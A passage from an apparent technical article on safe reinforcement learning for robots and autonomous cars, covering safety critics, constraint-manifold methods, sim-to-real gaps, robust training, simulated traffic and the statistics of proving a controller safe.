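2. During training, the task policy proposes an action and the critic estimates its risk.
3. If the risk is within the threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the recovery policy chooses a different one.
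4. The program records the result and updates both policies and the critic.

If the task policy proposes moving left into an obstacle and the recovery policy moves the robot right instead, the program stores the proposal "left" with the result of moving right. The task policy then learns that proposing "left" there gets it no closer to the obstacle's far side. When Thananjeyan and colleagues left out this step in a simulated task, the robot rarely succeeded.

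The physical test used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate, cable-driven arms. Using only images from an overhead camera, the robot had to move the tip of its arm to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching the obstacles around it. The critic first learned from 6,000 recorded steps, 649 of which involved violations. The researchers then ran each method three times.

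Each method's score was its number of successes plus 1, divided by its number of violations plus 1. Recovery RL scored about three times as high as the better of two alternatives, one with a Lagrange multiplier and one with no constraint. The ratio is useful for comparing methods but is a poor measure of absolute safety, because a robot with 20 successes and 1 violation gets the same score as one with 209 successes and 19 violations.

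All of Recovery RL's violations in this test happened while the task policy was in control, so the critic had failed to detect the danger. In a simulated task where the robot had to pull a block out from among others, more than 95% of violations happened after the recovery policy had taken over. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the robot could call a human supervisor when recovery is difficult. This might have helped in the block task, but not on the surgical robot, where nothing would have triggered the call.

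### Making unsafe motions unavailable

If engineers know the limits and how the robot moves, they can redefine its actions so that every action the policy can choose respects the limits. The robot then doesn't have to learn the limits from failures. Liu and colleagues' method, ATACOM, works this way.

For a robot hand above a table, the height h above the lowest permitted position must not fall below zero. ATACOM adds a slack variable, μ, for the remaining margin, so here μ = h. The combinations of position and slack that satisfy this equation form a surface called the constraint manifold, and the policy can choose only motions along it.

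Sideways motion doesn't change the height, so it is always available. Vertical motion changes h and μ together, and the method slows this change as the slack runs out. In a simple version, the vertical speed v is tied to a slack command w by v = 10hw, with h in metres. If full speed is 1 and each action has a fixed length, so that v² + w² = 1, the vertical speed is:

v = 10h / √(1 + 100h²)

The table shows how much of full speed is available in each direction. The last column shows a later variant of the method.

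| Height above the limit | Sideways | Down | Up, original method | Up, directional constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 100% | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| 10 cm | 100% | 71% | 71% | 100% |
| 2 cm | 100% | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| 1 mm | 100% | 1% | 1% | 100% |

If the policy outputs a diagonal motion down towards the table when the hand is at a height of 1 millimetre, the hand moves almost horizontally. The policy can therefore take random actions without pushing the hand past the limit.

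The controller also compensates for changes outside the policy's control, such as an obstacle moving towards the robot, and pulls the robot back if it has crossed a limit. The underlying condition is closely related to a control barrier function, but ATACOM converts each action into a permitted one with a direct calculation instead of solving a quadratic program.

The original method slows the hand as much when it moves away from the table as when it approaches. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. Before adjusting an action, the program checks which limits the action would bring the hand closer to and ignores the others. If the hand is near both a table and a wall, and the action moves it up and towards the wall, only the wall limit applies.

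In simulated air hockey and drone flight, with 15 training runs per method, directional constraints sped up learning and generally improved final performance. Violations stayed close to zero and were mostly similar or lower, except early in training. In the full air hockey task, the faster motion could cause small violations because the model left out the arm's low-level motor control. Magliano and colleagues have not tested directional constraints on hardware, where such modelling errors matter most.

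### Air hockey on a physical table

For the physical arm, Liu and colleagues set 21 limits. Fourteen covered the joints' positions. The other seven kept the mallet at the right height and inside the table's edges, and kept the elbow and shoulder clear of the table.

Training from scratch on the robot would have taken more than 100 hours. At 50 actions a second, the required 3 million steps take only about 17 hours, so most of the time would have gone to tasks such as resetting the puck. The researchers therefore started with the policy trained in simulation. For the first 100 shots, they kept it unchanged and retrained only the network that predicts future reward, because the predictions it had learned in simulation were wrong enough to damage the policy.

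The policy still got worse at first, scoring less often after 500 shots than when it started. After 3,000 shots, which took about 24 hours, it scored on 71% of 100 test shots. A conventional planner scored on 30%, though it hit the puck harder. The learned policy had adapted to the drift on the right side of the table, which the planner did not account for. A second robot with a vacuum gripper put the puck back after each shot.

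The largest violation in the test shots was close to zero. This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how often the robot broke a limit during its 3,000 training shots. In simulation with an accurate model, the robot broke a limit in 0.1% of training episodes, mainly because the controller acted only 50 times a second and didn't track its commands perfectly. At the same rate, the physical robot would have broken a limit in about three of its training shots.

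The simulations also show how much the method depends on its model. When the model overestimated the arm's maximum speed, the policy commanded motions that the arm couldn't perform, and violations increased. Underestimating the speed generally reduced violations, but the shots were slower and less successful. An engineer who is unsure of a robot's capabilities should therefore use a low estimate, at least at first.

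### Planning for several possible models

Sometimes engineers know the limits but not exactly how the machine will respond. A program can then learn a model of the machine from data and allow for errors in the model. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this with several models at once:

1. The program builds a set of models that all fit the data so far but differ where data is scarce.
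2. It simulates possible policies in every model and rules out any whose expected cost exceeds a slightly reduced budget in even one of them.
3. From the remaining policies, it chooses the one with the highest predicted reward that would also collect enough new information.
4. The machine runs the policy for one episode, and the program updates its models.

Suppose a car has a cost budget of 5, and five models predict costs of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8 for a fast route past an obstacle. The average is 4, so a program that checked only the average would accept the route. This method rejects it because one plausible model predicts 8. After some slower runs, the predictions might narrow to 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4, and the method would then accept the fast route even if the budget were reduced to 4.5.

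The requirement to collect information replaces the usual exploration bonus, which is hard to tune. If the highest-reward policy already visits enough uncertain situations, the requirement has no effect. *ActSafe*, a 2025 method by Yarden As and colleagues, instead explores for a set number of episodes before pursuing reward. In a simulated pendulum task, the newer method found a good policy sooner.

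Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy used during training stays within its expected-cost budget, though the cost of a single run can still exceed it. The proof requires at least one policy known in advance to be safe, and enough sampled models that one of them is close to reality. The program reduces the budget by an amount that grows with the square of the episode's length, so doubling the length quadruples the reduction, which makes long tasks difficult.

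The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a barrier of tyres, making 60 decisions a second. Recorded real-world drives provided the starting knowledge. Safety was measured by the kinetic energy lost in collisions with the tyres. Over three training runs, the car improved on its starting policy and, according to the researchers, stayed safe throughout. A version that checked only the average prediction lost more energy in collisions. The test supports the basic idea, but the proof doesn't cover the car. The proof applies to Gaussian processes, a statistical method that gives an error range for each prediction, and the car used an ensemble of neural networks.

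### Learning in a full-size car

A driver who can take over is the oldest safeguard for learning on the road. In 2018, Alex Kendall and colleagues at Wayve, a British self-driving company, trained a car to follow a lane using images from a single camera, starting from a randomly initialised policy. Whenever the car made a serious mistake, the safety driver took control and the episode ended. The reward was based on how far the car had travelled by then. After a handful of episodes, the car could follow a 250-metre stretch of road.

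Safety depended almost entirely on the driver, who recognised danger, steered the car out of it and put it back in position for the next attempt. This is reasonable at low speed on a quiet road. During a one-second reaction time, a car travels about 3 metres at 10 km/h but 28 metres at 100 km/h. In dense traffic, the driver could react too late, and may react more slowly still after watching the car behave well for hours.

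Later work uses a conventional driving program as the fallback. In 2023, Zhong Cao and colleagues described a system that improves its policy with data collected while driving. The car uses the learned policy only where the data gives enough confidence that the policy will do at least as well as the conventional program. They tested the system in simulation and on an experimental vehicle, and reported that it matched or outperformed the conventional program at every stage of learning.

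This design gives the learned policy a clear standard to meet, and the car has a usable driving program from the first day. However, its safety depends on a good conventional program and an accurate confidence estimate. A few dozen trouble-free passes through a junction can't reveal a rare fault. The car also has to switch while it can still stop in time.

### What the robot must know before it starts

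A safety critic has to be trained on failures. The surgical robot learned from deliberate collisions, which is acceptable when the collisions are gentle and the obstacles are cheap. SafeMimic used simulated failures, but its developers had to list the types of failure in advance and build simulated scenes similar to the real ones. A critic trained on collisions with solid furniture might rate a glass door as safe because the depth camera does not detect the glass, and the robot would then hit the door.

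ATACOM does not require failures, but it does require information about where the obstacles are and how they move. Liu and colleagues tested this requirement in simulation with a hand-written policy that steered a robot to a target among ten obstacles moving in fixed patterns. The table shows how often the robot reached the target without a collision in 1,000 runs per setting.

| Top speed of the obstacles | Exact velocities known | Velocities estimated from noisy positions | Obstacles treated as stationary |
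|---|---|---|---|
| Half the robot's | 100% | 93% | 55% |
| Same as the robot's | 90% | 64% | 34% |
| 1.5 times the robot's | 87% | 58% | 24% |

Even with exact velocities, the robot sometimes failed because several obstacles closed in and left no safe action. ATACOM enforces its constraints only for the next moment. Avoiding these situations takes a constraint that covers a longer horizon, such as one based on reachable sets, or a critic that has learned which situations lead to them.

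The need to reset between attempts also limits how much a robot can practise alone. SafeMimic can close a drawer it has just opened, but it can't pick up an object it has dropped. The method used on the race car assumes that each episode starts afresh, so in practice a person has to carry the car back. In the air hockey work, a second robot did the resets, but this was possible only because resetting meant moving one puck on a flat table.

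## Why limits met in simulation are broken in reality

Training on a physical machine is slow, so developers usually train a policy in simulation and then transfer it to the machine. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how the policy behaves in simulation and on the machine. For example, the H1 humanoid with a run-time filter broke no limits in simulation but exceeded its joint speed limits on hardware.

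*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) distinguishes differences in physics between simulation and reality from differences in how a policy behaves in each, because a policy that tolerates errors can work well even when the simulator is inaccurate.

### Where the gap comes from

| Source | What simulators often leave out | How a limit can break |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | True mass and friction, bending parts, falling battery voltage | The machine stops later or swings further than expected |
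| Delay | Motor lag, slow communication, uneven computing time | A correction arrives too late |
| Contact | Surfaces that deform, friction that changes with speed | A gripper slips or presses too hard |
| Sensing | Lens flare, missing depth readings, noise that depends on the surface | The robot misjudges the distance to an obstacle |
| People | Irrational reactions, or reactions that depend on the situation | Someone steps where no simulated person ever did |

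According to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), accurate modelling can often correct mismatches in a robot's shape, joint limits and calibration. Friction, contact and motor delay are harder to correct, because current simulators capture them only partly and many simplify contact further to save computing time.

A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 3 metres during a 100-millisecond delay that the simulator did not model. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) treats computing delay as a separate source of the gap between simulation and reality, alongside physics and sensing, and recommends that researchers publish the whole distribution of delays. An average of 20 milliseconds could hide an occasional delay of 200 milliseconds, during which the same car travels 6 metres.

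The simulator can also miscalculate the cost, an error that better physics doesn't correct. To run fast, simulators replace detailed shapes with simple ones and check for collisions only at intervals. If a fingertip moves at 1 metre per second and the simulator checks every 10 milliseconds, the fingertip moves 1 centimetre between checks, so it could pass through the rim of a glass at zero cost. *Physical AI* (2026) describes the same problem in measuring success. A simulator may count a part as inserted because it reached the right depth, although it would not hold in a real fixture.

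*Physical AI* recommends finding errors in the simulated dynamics by sending identical commands to the simulator and the machine and comparing the responses. These errors may look small, but they grow once the policy is in control, because it reacts to each one and reaches states it would not have reached in simulation. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) warns that some simulators give different results for the same test, so engineers also need to repeat the simulated run.

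### Why limits transfer worse than rewards

A policy that maximises reward under a constraint usually ends up close to the limit, because staying further away often means giving up reward. A small error in the simulator then reduces the real reward only slightly but can push the policy over the limit.

The car in the earlier example travels at 15 metres per second, brakes at 3 metres per second squared and needs 37.5 metres to stop. It might learn to brake so late that it stops 1 metre short of a stationary lorry. If the real brakes are 5% weaker, the car needs about 39.5 metres and hits the lorry at roughly 2.4 metres per second. The same 5% error barely changes its journey time, so it would hardly affect a reward based on progress.

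Training also rewards a policy for exploiting the simulator's errors. If a simulator underestimates the danger of sharp turns, the policy learns to make more of them because they save time at little apparent risk. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can perform very well in simulation merely by exploiting such errors, which makes it dangerous to transfer to the real world.

### How far the real cost can exceed the simulated cost

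As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, derive an upper limit on the cost of a policy on the real machine:

C_real ≤ C_sim + (γL / (1 − γ)) × D

C_sim is the policy's average cost across the simulators used in training. D is the distance between the next state in simulation and the next state in reality, averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation. Where the next state is random, the distance is between the two probability distributions. L is the most that future cost can change when the state changes by one unit, and γ is the discount factor for later costs.

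Suppose γ is 0.99, a shift of 1 metre changes the future cost by at most 5, and the simulators are wrong by an average of 1 millimetre per step. The second term is then 99 × 5 × 0.001, or about 0.5. A policy with a simulated cost of 4.8 could have a real cost of up to 5.3, which exceeds a budget of 5. Training would have to bring the simulated cost down to about 4.5 to ensure that the real cost stays within the budget.

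The mismatch D depends on the policy as well as the simulator. For example, simple physics describes a car well when it corners gently, but not when it skids. Training can therefore reduce the second term by keeping the policy away from states where the simulator is unreliable.

### Why averaging over many simulators is not enough

Domain randomization is the usual way to prepare a policy for a machine whose physical properties are uncertain. It trains the policy in many simulators with different friction, mass or motor strength. When the task has a constraint, training maximises the average reward across the simulators while keeping the average cost within the limit.

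Suppose a car trains on five simulated floors, ordered from most grip to least, and its safety costs on them are 0, 0, 1, 4 and 15. The average is 4, which meets a limit of 5. If the real floor resembles the fifth, the car's cost there will be about three times the limit.

As and colleagues construct a case in which the policy fails even though every simulator agrees, so averaging isn't the only problem. A machine can choose between two manoeuvres that may lead to a state that earns reward but is unsafe. In every simulator, the first leads there 55% of the time and the second 50%, and the safety limit is exactly 55%. Training picks the first because it earns more reward. On the real machine the figures are 60% and 55%, so only the second meets the limit. The same thing can happen however small the simulators' error is, because training leaves no margin below the limit.

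Training on a wider range of conditions does not always keep a policy within its budget. For a simulated race car, As and colleagues widened the training range of a throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. The policy still exceeded its budget in a test simulator with more realistic tyres, which no throttle setting can reproduce.

### Adding disagreement between simulators to the cost

Nobody can measure the mismatch D without data from the real machine. SPiDR uses the disagreement between simulators as a substitute:

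1. The program creates a set of simulators with different physical settings.
2. The policy chooses an action in one of them, which returns a reward, a cost and the next state.
3. The program simulates the same action from the same state in several other simulators. It calculates the variance of each part of the predicted next state and adds the variances up.
4. It multiplies this sum by a weight λ and adds the result to the cost. (This λ is a fixed setting, not the Lagrange multiplier.)
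5. An ordinary constrained algorithm trains the policy with the increased cost and the original budget.

Suppose five simulators predict a car's sideways speed after a sharp turn as 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 metres per second. The variance of these predictions is 0.02. With λ at 45, a value from the race car experiments, the turn adds 0.9 to the cost. After a gentle turn the predictions might be 0.99, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.01, which adds about 0.002. The policy can still make sharp turns, but they use up its cost budget much faster than gentle ones.

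In the simulated tests, eight simulators in step 3 were enough to keep the policy within budget, and using up to 32 lengthened training only slightly.

### A race car and a four-legged robot

As and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation and tested them on a remote-controlled race car and on the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The car had to reach a target without hitting any of three obstacles, and the robot had to follow commands to walk and turn.

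| | Race car | Unitree Go1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials on the machine, per policy | 5 | 10 |
| What has a cost | Kinetic energy while in an obstacle's area; 1 per step outside the arena | 1 per step with any joint beyond 75% of its limit |
| Domain randomization, in simulation | Within budget | Within budget |
| Domain randomization, on the machine | Over budget | Over budget |
| SPiDR, on the machine | Within budget | Within budget |

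SPiDR's extra caution did not reduce performance much. On the Go1, SPiDR and domain randomization lost a similar amount of reward when they moved to hardware. On the race car, SPiDR earned more reward than domain randomization, whose faster policies often overshot the target. The Go1 result also held with a different learning algorithm.

A simpler remedy is to train with a smaller budget. When As and colleagues tried this on the race car, the real cost fell but stayed too high, even with a training budget of zero. The algorithm couldn't find a policy that met that budget even in simulation. A smaller budget also requires the same extra caution everywhere, including on straight stretches where the simulator is accurate.

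The method that As and colleagues call "zero-shot", meaning that transfer uses no data from the real machine, still needs real trials to determine the final value of λ. They recommend starting on the machine with a large λ and lowering it until the measured cost is close to the budget. The first run can be safe, but only if the engineer's initial guess for λ is large enough.

#### What the guarantee assumes

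As and colleagues prove that a policy stays within its expected-cost budget on the real machine if the added cost is at least as large as the true effect of the mismatch between simulation and reality. The disagreement between simulators only estimates that effect. The estimate is large enough only if the real machine behaves much like the average of the simulators and the simulators don't all predict exactly the same next state.

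The second condition matters because simulators can all make the same wrong prediction. If none of them models a delay in the motors, they all predict a prompt response, and the program adds almost nothing to the cost. The simulated tests offer some reassurance. In several of them, the researchers changed a property that had stayed fixed in training, such as the robot's mass or body length. SPiDR still met its budget in all six tasks, while ordinary domain randomization met it in none.

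The proof also assumes that a small change in the state causes only a limited change in future cost. This is reasonable for a joint that drifts slowly towards its limit, but less so for a collision, where a shift of a few millimetres can turn a near miss into a crash.

Ten trials are reasonable evidence about the Go1's average cost under the conditions tested, because each trial contains thousands of steps and the joint sensors measure the cost directly. They are weak evidence about rare failures. The robot completed every trial without falling, but a robot that falls in 1 trial out of 20 would still complete ten without falling 60% of the time. The tests also don't cover worn joints, a heavy load or a person in the way.

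### Training for the worst case

Robust constrained methods replace the average over simulators with the worst case. As *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) defines the problem, every constraint has to hold under the worst dynamics in a chosen set. Writing P for the dynamics, the problem with one cost is:

maximise over π: min over P of E[Σ rₜ], subject to max over P of E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d

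The policy with costs of 0, 0, 1, 4 and 15 would fail this test, since 15 exceeds the budget of 5.

The dynamics that are worst for reward may not be worst for cost. Suppose a car earns a reward of 8 with a cost of 6 on a slippery floor, and a reward of 4 with a cost of 1 when its motor is weak. A program that subtracts half the cost from the reward gets 5 for the slippery floor and 3.5 for the weak motor. It would select the weak motor as the worst case, even though the cost is higher on the slippery floor.

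Ganguly (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, notes that methods based on Lagrange multipliers lose their usual theoretical justification in this setting. His method reduces the worst-case cost while the policy is over budget and otherwise raises the worst-case reward.

A worst-case guarantee holds only for the set of dynamics the engineer chooses. If the set includes every combination of low grip, heavy load and slow motors, the machine may hardly move under the safest policy. If the set is too small, it may not include the real machine's dynamics. With SPiDR, the engineer faces a similar choice when picking simulators, but the method fits more easily into existing training software.

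As and colleagues also tested RAMU, a robust method from 2023 that makes pessimistic estimates from a single simulator. On the Go1 it followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. RAMU trained without domain randomization, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of pessimism. As and colleagues suggest that combining pessimism with domain randomization might work better.

### Limits that must hold at every step

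SPiDR and the robust methods limit expected cost, which tends to rise gradually as the mismatch between simulation and reality grows. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026) point out in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* that safety under a stricter limit may not decline so gradually. A policy that never leaves the safe area in a simple model can leave it on the full machine.

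They study a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. To save computing time, the policy trains in a model where the drone takes on any commanded tilt instantly. On the full drone, a conventional controller has to turn it to that tilt, so the actual tilt lags behind the command. If the policy keeps the simple model safe for a whole flight with probability of at least 1 − δ, the probability for the full drone is at least:

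1 − δ − (K / (1 − α)) × (e + βV)

Here e is the initial tilt error, α is the share of the error that remains after each step, and V is the total amount by which the commands change over the flight. β measures how much each change in command adds to the error, and K measures how strongly tilt error affects the drone's motion.

Suppose δ is 0.01, K is 0.5, e is 0.01, β is 0.2 and V is 0.2. The guaranteed probability is 94% with a fast controller that halves the error at each step, but only 74% with a slow one that leaves 90% of the error at each step. Smoother commands also raise this probability because they reduce V. On a long flight with constant manoeuvring, V can grow so large that the guarantee is worthless, although the drone may still be safe.

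### Reaching the machine in stages

A developer can also move a policy from simulation to reality in steps. In 2023, Kai-Chieh Hsu and colleagues proposed a method called Sim-to-Lab-to-Real, which adds a stage between the fast simulator and deployment. This stage is described by As and colleagues as further training in a more accurate simulator. The extra training can correct many of the policy's mistakes without harming anyone, but errors shared by both simulators remain, and the more accurate one takes a lot of computing power.

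In 2022, Rituraj Kaushik and colleagues trained a collection of policies in simulation, then used measurements from the physical robot to choose which one to try next. They looked for policies that performed well and avoided any that seemed unsafe.

A test can combine real and simulated parts. For example, a developer could run the driving software on the car's own computer while simulating the road and traffic. This would reveal delays in the computer but not an error in the tyre model.

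The measurements can also improve the simulator. In system identification, engineers adjust the simulated mass, friction and delay until the simulator reproduces the machine's recorded motion. If the simulator's equations have the wrong form, for example because they treat a flexible arm as rigid, no values will reproduce that motion. A neural network can then learn the remaining error and correct each prediction. Leonard Bauersfeld and colleagues used one to add missing forces to an aerodynamic model of a fast quadrotor. Such a correction is reliable only in situations the data covers, and engineers can't collect much data on crashes.

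### Simulated traffic

A driving simulator also has to reproduce other people's decisions. The simplest approach is to replay recorded traffic, but replayed cars can't react. If the learning car brakes earlier than the recorded driver did and the car behind hits it, the simulator may assign a cost to sensible braking.

In the nuPlan benchmark, based on about 1,300 hours of recorded driving, other vehicles can instead follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its desired speed and the gap ahead. Pedestrians and cyclists still don't react. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, explains that their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model.

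IDM drivers ignore cars in neighbouring lanes, even one that is trying to merge, and then brake too hard once it is in front of them. A policy can exploit this by forcing its way into gaps. Suppose it cuts into one tight gap per trip and every simulated driver brakes in time, so its simulated collision rate is zero. If 1 in 50 real drivers fails to brake in time, the real rate is 0.02 collisions per trip, twice a budget of 0.01.

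*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the formula with a neural network trained on recordings of drivers. The paper compared both with the recorded traffic in 8-second simulations of difficult situations, using the same program to control the test car. A zero in the second column would mean that times to collision had the same distribution as in the recorded traffic.

| Traffic | Difference in times to collision | Variety of paths | Collisions with the test car |
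|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed recordings | — | 0.988 | 1.53% |
| IDM drivers | 0.0615 | 0.841 | 2.33% |
| Learned drivers | 0.0149 | 0.987 | 1.45% |

The learned drivers were much closer to real traffic on the first two measures. The IDM drivers were too uniform and were involved in more collisions with the test car, which Peng and colleagues attribute to late reactions. But the IDM drivers never left the road, whereas the learned drivers did so in 4.79% of cases. The recorded vehicles had a similar rate (4.36%), so the map may account for some of these cases.

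*When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) measured how the choice of simulated drivers affects results by testing 14 driving programs with IDM traffic and with SMART, another model learned from recordings. Nearly all overall scores were worse with SMART, so the usual IDM test had made the programs look better than they were. However, many programs did better with SMART in lane changes and turns, where real drivers negotiate, unlike IDM drivers. A collision rate measured in IDM traffic could therefore be too low or too high, depending on the manoeuvre.

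Programs that had practised in a simulator where their actions had consequences, as in reinforcement learning, drove best and most consistently. *CaRL* (2025) reports a similar advantage for its reinforcement-learning policy, which scored 91.3 out of 100 in replayed traffic and 90.6 among simulated drivers that react to other cars, based on the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Programs trained to imitate human drivers had more trouble when the traffic began to react.

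When Hagedorn and colleagues made lane changes much harder, all the programs reached their limits. The rule-based ones deteriorated gradually, but the learned ones failed abruptly. This is a serious problem for extrapolating from simulation, because a learned policy may perform well in traffic only slightly easier than the traffic in which it fails.

Part of the change in score may also come from how the score is calculated. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) finds that some nuPlan measures reward a car for staying close to the recorded human route. Once other drivers react, that route may no longer be available, and a car can lose points for taking a safe alternative. Collision rates are easier to interpret than scores that combine such measures.

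Both traffic studies compared one simulator with another. They show that a policy's safety record depends on the simulated drivers, but they do not measure how far its record in either simulator is from its record on a real road.

### Reconstructed streets and learned video

A policy that drives from camera images also needs realistic images in simulation. Simulators used to draw streets from hand-made 3D models, which look different from photographs. Newer systems reconstruct a real street from recordings. One common technique, Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as many soft coloured blobs and adjusts them until they reproduce the recorded images. The simulator can then show the street from new positions as the car moves.

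*Cam2Sim* (2026) applies this to CARLA, the driving simulator that Yan and colleagues used. It recreates a real urban drive and tests a camera-based driving model on it. The model completed every run with the reconstructed images but consistently failed with CARLA's ordinary ones. The ordinary images made the model look worse than it was, so an engineer relying on them might have tried to correct faults that came from the graphics.

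The result covers one driving scenario and one kind of error. Realistic images don't make the simulated tyres grip correctly or the other drivers react like people. The recording also contains only what happened that day, so a developer who wants to test what happens when a child runs into the road has to add the child and, again, assume how the child moves.

Learned world models, such as the one SafeDojo uses to train robot arms, predict the effects of each action as well as the images. SafeDojo's robot still hit obstacles in a task where the model predicted a safety cost well below the limit. A learned model can replace hand-written physics, but its errors are harder to find because it has no friction or mass setting that an engineer can check against the real machine.

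## Showing that a learned controller is safe enough

Before a learned controller may work near people, someone other than its developers, such as a regulator or an independent team inside the company, usually has to accept the evidence that it is safe. A low average cost in simulation is weak evidence, because the simulator may be wrong and many runs may exceed the limit even when the average does not.

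### What an average cost leaves out

In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) present AMLAS-RL, a method for building a safety case in stages while developers train the policy. They tried it on a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach its destination without colliding with an obstacle or spending long in unsafe zones. The developers trained the policy with fixed penalties rather than a cost budget. A separate team then tested it using a test plan the developers had not seen.

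| Measure | Requirement | 500 random starts | 250 starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions completed | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps | 15.5 steps | 23.5 steps |
| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The policy met all three requirements from random starts but failed two of them near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise revising the training and test plans.

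Even the results from random starts are weaker evidence than they look. With 500 trials, a completion rate of 60.8% is compatible with a true rate of about 57%. The requirement on unsafe zones applies to each mission, so an average of 15.5 steps doesn't show how many missions exceeded the limit of 20.

The team also used a model checker, a program that calculates the probability of an outcome from a simplified model of the system. The paper prints its two probability limits the wrong way round, so as written they require the vehicle to collide in at least 60% of missions. The reported results suggest that this is only a mistake in the text, but an assessor has to look for such errors because a proof of the wrong property doesn't show that the controller is safe.

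### How many miles without a death

The main difficulty with rare events is the amount of testing required. If a car causes deaths at a rate of p per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without one is about e^(−pn). This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so after n miles without a death, an assessor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n.

The table applies this rule to the death rate on American roads. The 2025 figure comes from *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026), published by NHTSA, the US road safety agency, which has since projected a lower rate for the first quarter of 2026.

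| Benchmark | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|---|
| Round figure | 1.2 | 250 million |
| 2025 | 1.10 | 272 million |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.99 | 303 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need more than 12 years to cover 272 million miles. If one person died during the test, the requirement would rise to about 431 million miles.

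The blog Driverless Future argues that such calculations should count fatal crashes instead of deaths, because one crash can kill several people. It cites 35,091 deaths in 32,166 fatal crashes. If the same ratio held in 2025, the required distance would rise from 272 million miles to about 297 million.

Many safe cars would also fail this test. A car as safe as the 2025 average has a 5% chance of driving 272 million miles without a death. A car with half the average death rate has a 22% chance, and one with a tenth of it has a 74% chance. A car with a true death rate 20% below that of human drivers would need to drive far more, about 6 billion miles, for an even chance of proving that it was safer than they are.

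Kalra and Paddock reached the same conclusion in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for RAND, an American research institute. They estimated that demonstrating reliability would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles. The American road death rate was about 1.1 per 100 million miles in 2013 and almost the same in 2025, so the required mileage has hardly changed.

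### From a training budget to a rate per mile

A training budget of one collision per 100 episodes is looser than it sounds. If each episode covers 1 kilometre, the budget allows one collision every 62 miles, or about 1.6 million per 100 million miles.

Most collisions aren't fatal, so this figure isn't directly comparable with a death rate. But even if only one collision in 1,000 were fatal, the budget would allow about 1,600 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly 1,500 times the 2025 rate. The strictest driving budget described earlier, one unsafe event per 1,000 runs, would still allow about 150 times the 2025 rate.

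The amount of testing needed differs just as widely. An assessor could confirm the budget of 0.01 with about 300 collision-free episodes, whereas confirming a match with the 2025 death rate would take about 440 million episodes without a death. Even published experiments can include too few tests to confirm their own budgets. The developers of COX-Q tested each task 2,000 times against a limit of one event per 1,000 runs. If no events had occurred, those tests would have shown only that the rate was below 1.5 per 1,000.

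### Concentrating on dangerous encounters

Most miles of driving contain nothing that could cause a crash. A simulator can skip them and generate dangerous encounters far more often than they occur in traffic, as long as the program later corrects for the higher frequency.

Suppose another car cuts in sharply in 1 of every 10,000 real encounters. A tester simulates 2,000 encounters, makes half of them sharp cut-ins and observes 3 crashes, all after cut-ins. Cut-ins are 5,000 times as common in the simulation as in reality, so each crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash. The estimated rate is 3 ÷ 5,000 ÷ 2,000, or 3 crashes per 10 million encounters. With the natural mix of traffic, the tester would have to simulate about 10 million encounters to see 3 crashes.

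The hard part is finding the dangerous encounters. In 2023, Shuo Feng and colleagues trained simulated drivers to create them. Their method, dense reinforcement learning, removes uneventful moments from the training data so the simulated drivers learn only from moments that affect safety. They reported that it made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

*Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025) cites two successors from 2025, one that adapts the test traffic using dense reinforcement learning and another that speeds up tests of black-box driving systems using a statistical sampling method. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) describes a wider move from counting miles to testing selected scenarios, because critical events are rare and expensive to record.

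The saving depends on three assumptions:

- The tester knows how common each kind of encounter is. If sharp cut-ins happen in 1 of 5,000 encounters instead of 1 in 10,000, the true crash rate in the example is twice the estimate.
- The test includes every important kind of danger. A crash caused by a fallen mattress adds nothing to the estimate if the simulator has no mattresses.
- The car and the other drivers behave in simulation as they would on a road, which often isn't true in the rare situations that matter most.

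### Counting hard braking instead of crashes

A tester can also count more common events that often accompany crashes, such as hard braking. If human drivers brake hard once every 1,000 miles and a car does so 20% less often, the tester has an even chance of proving an improvement after about 68,000 miles. Proving the same improvement in deaths takes about 6 billion miles.

This assumes that the ratio of hard braking to crashes stays the same when a learned policy replaces a human driver, which there is little reason to expect. A policy that fails to detect a pedestrian doesn't brake, so its worst mistakes don't appear in the braking data.

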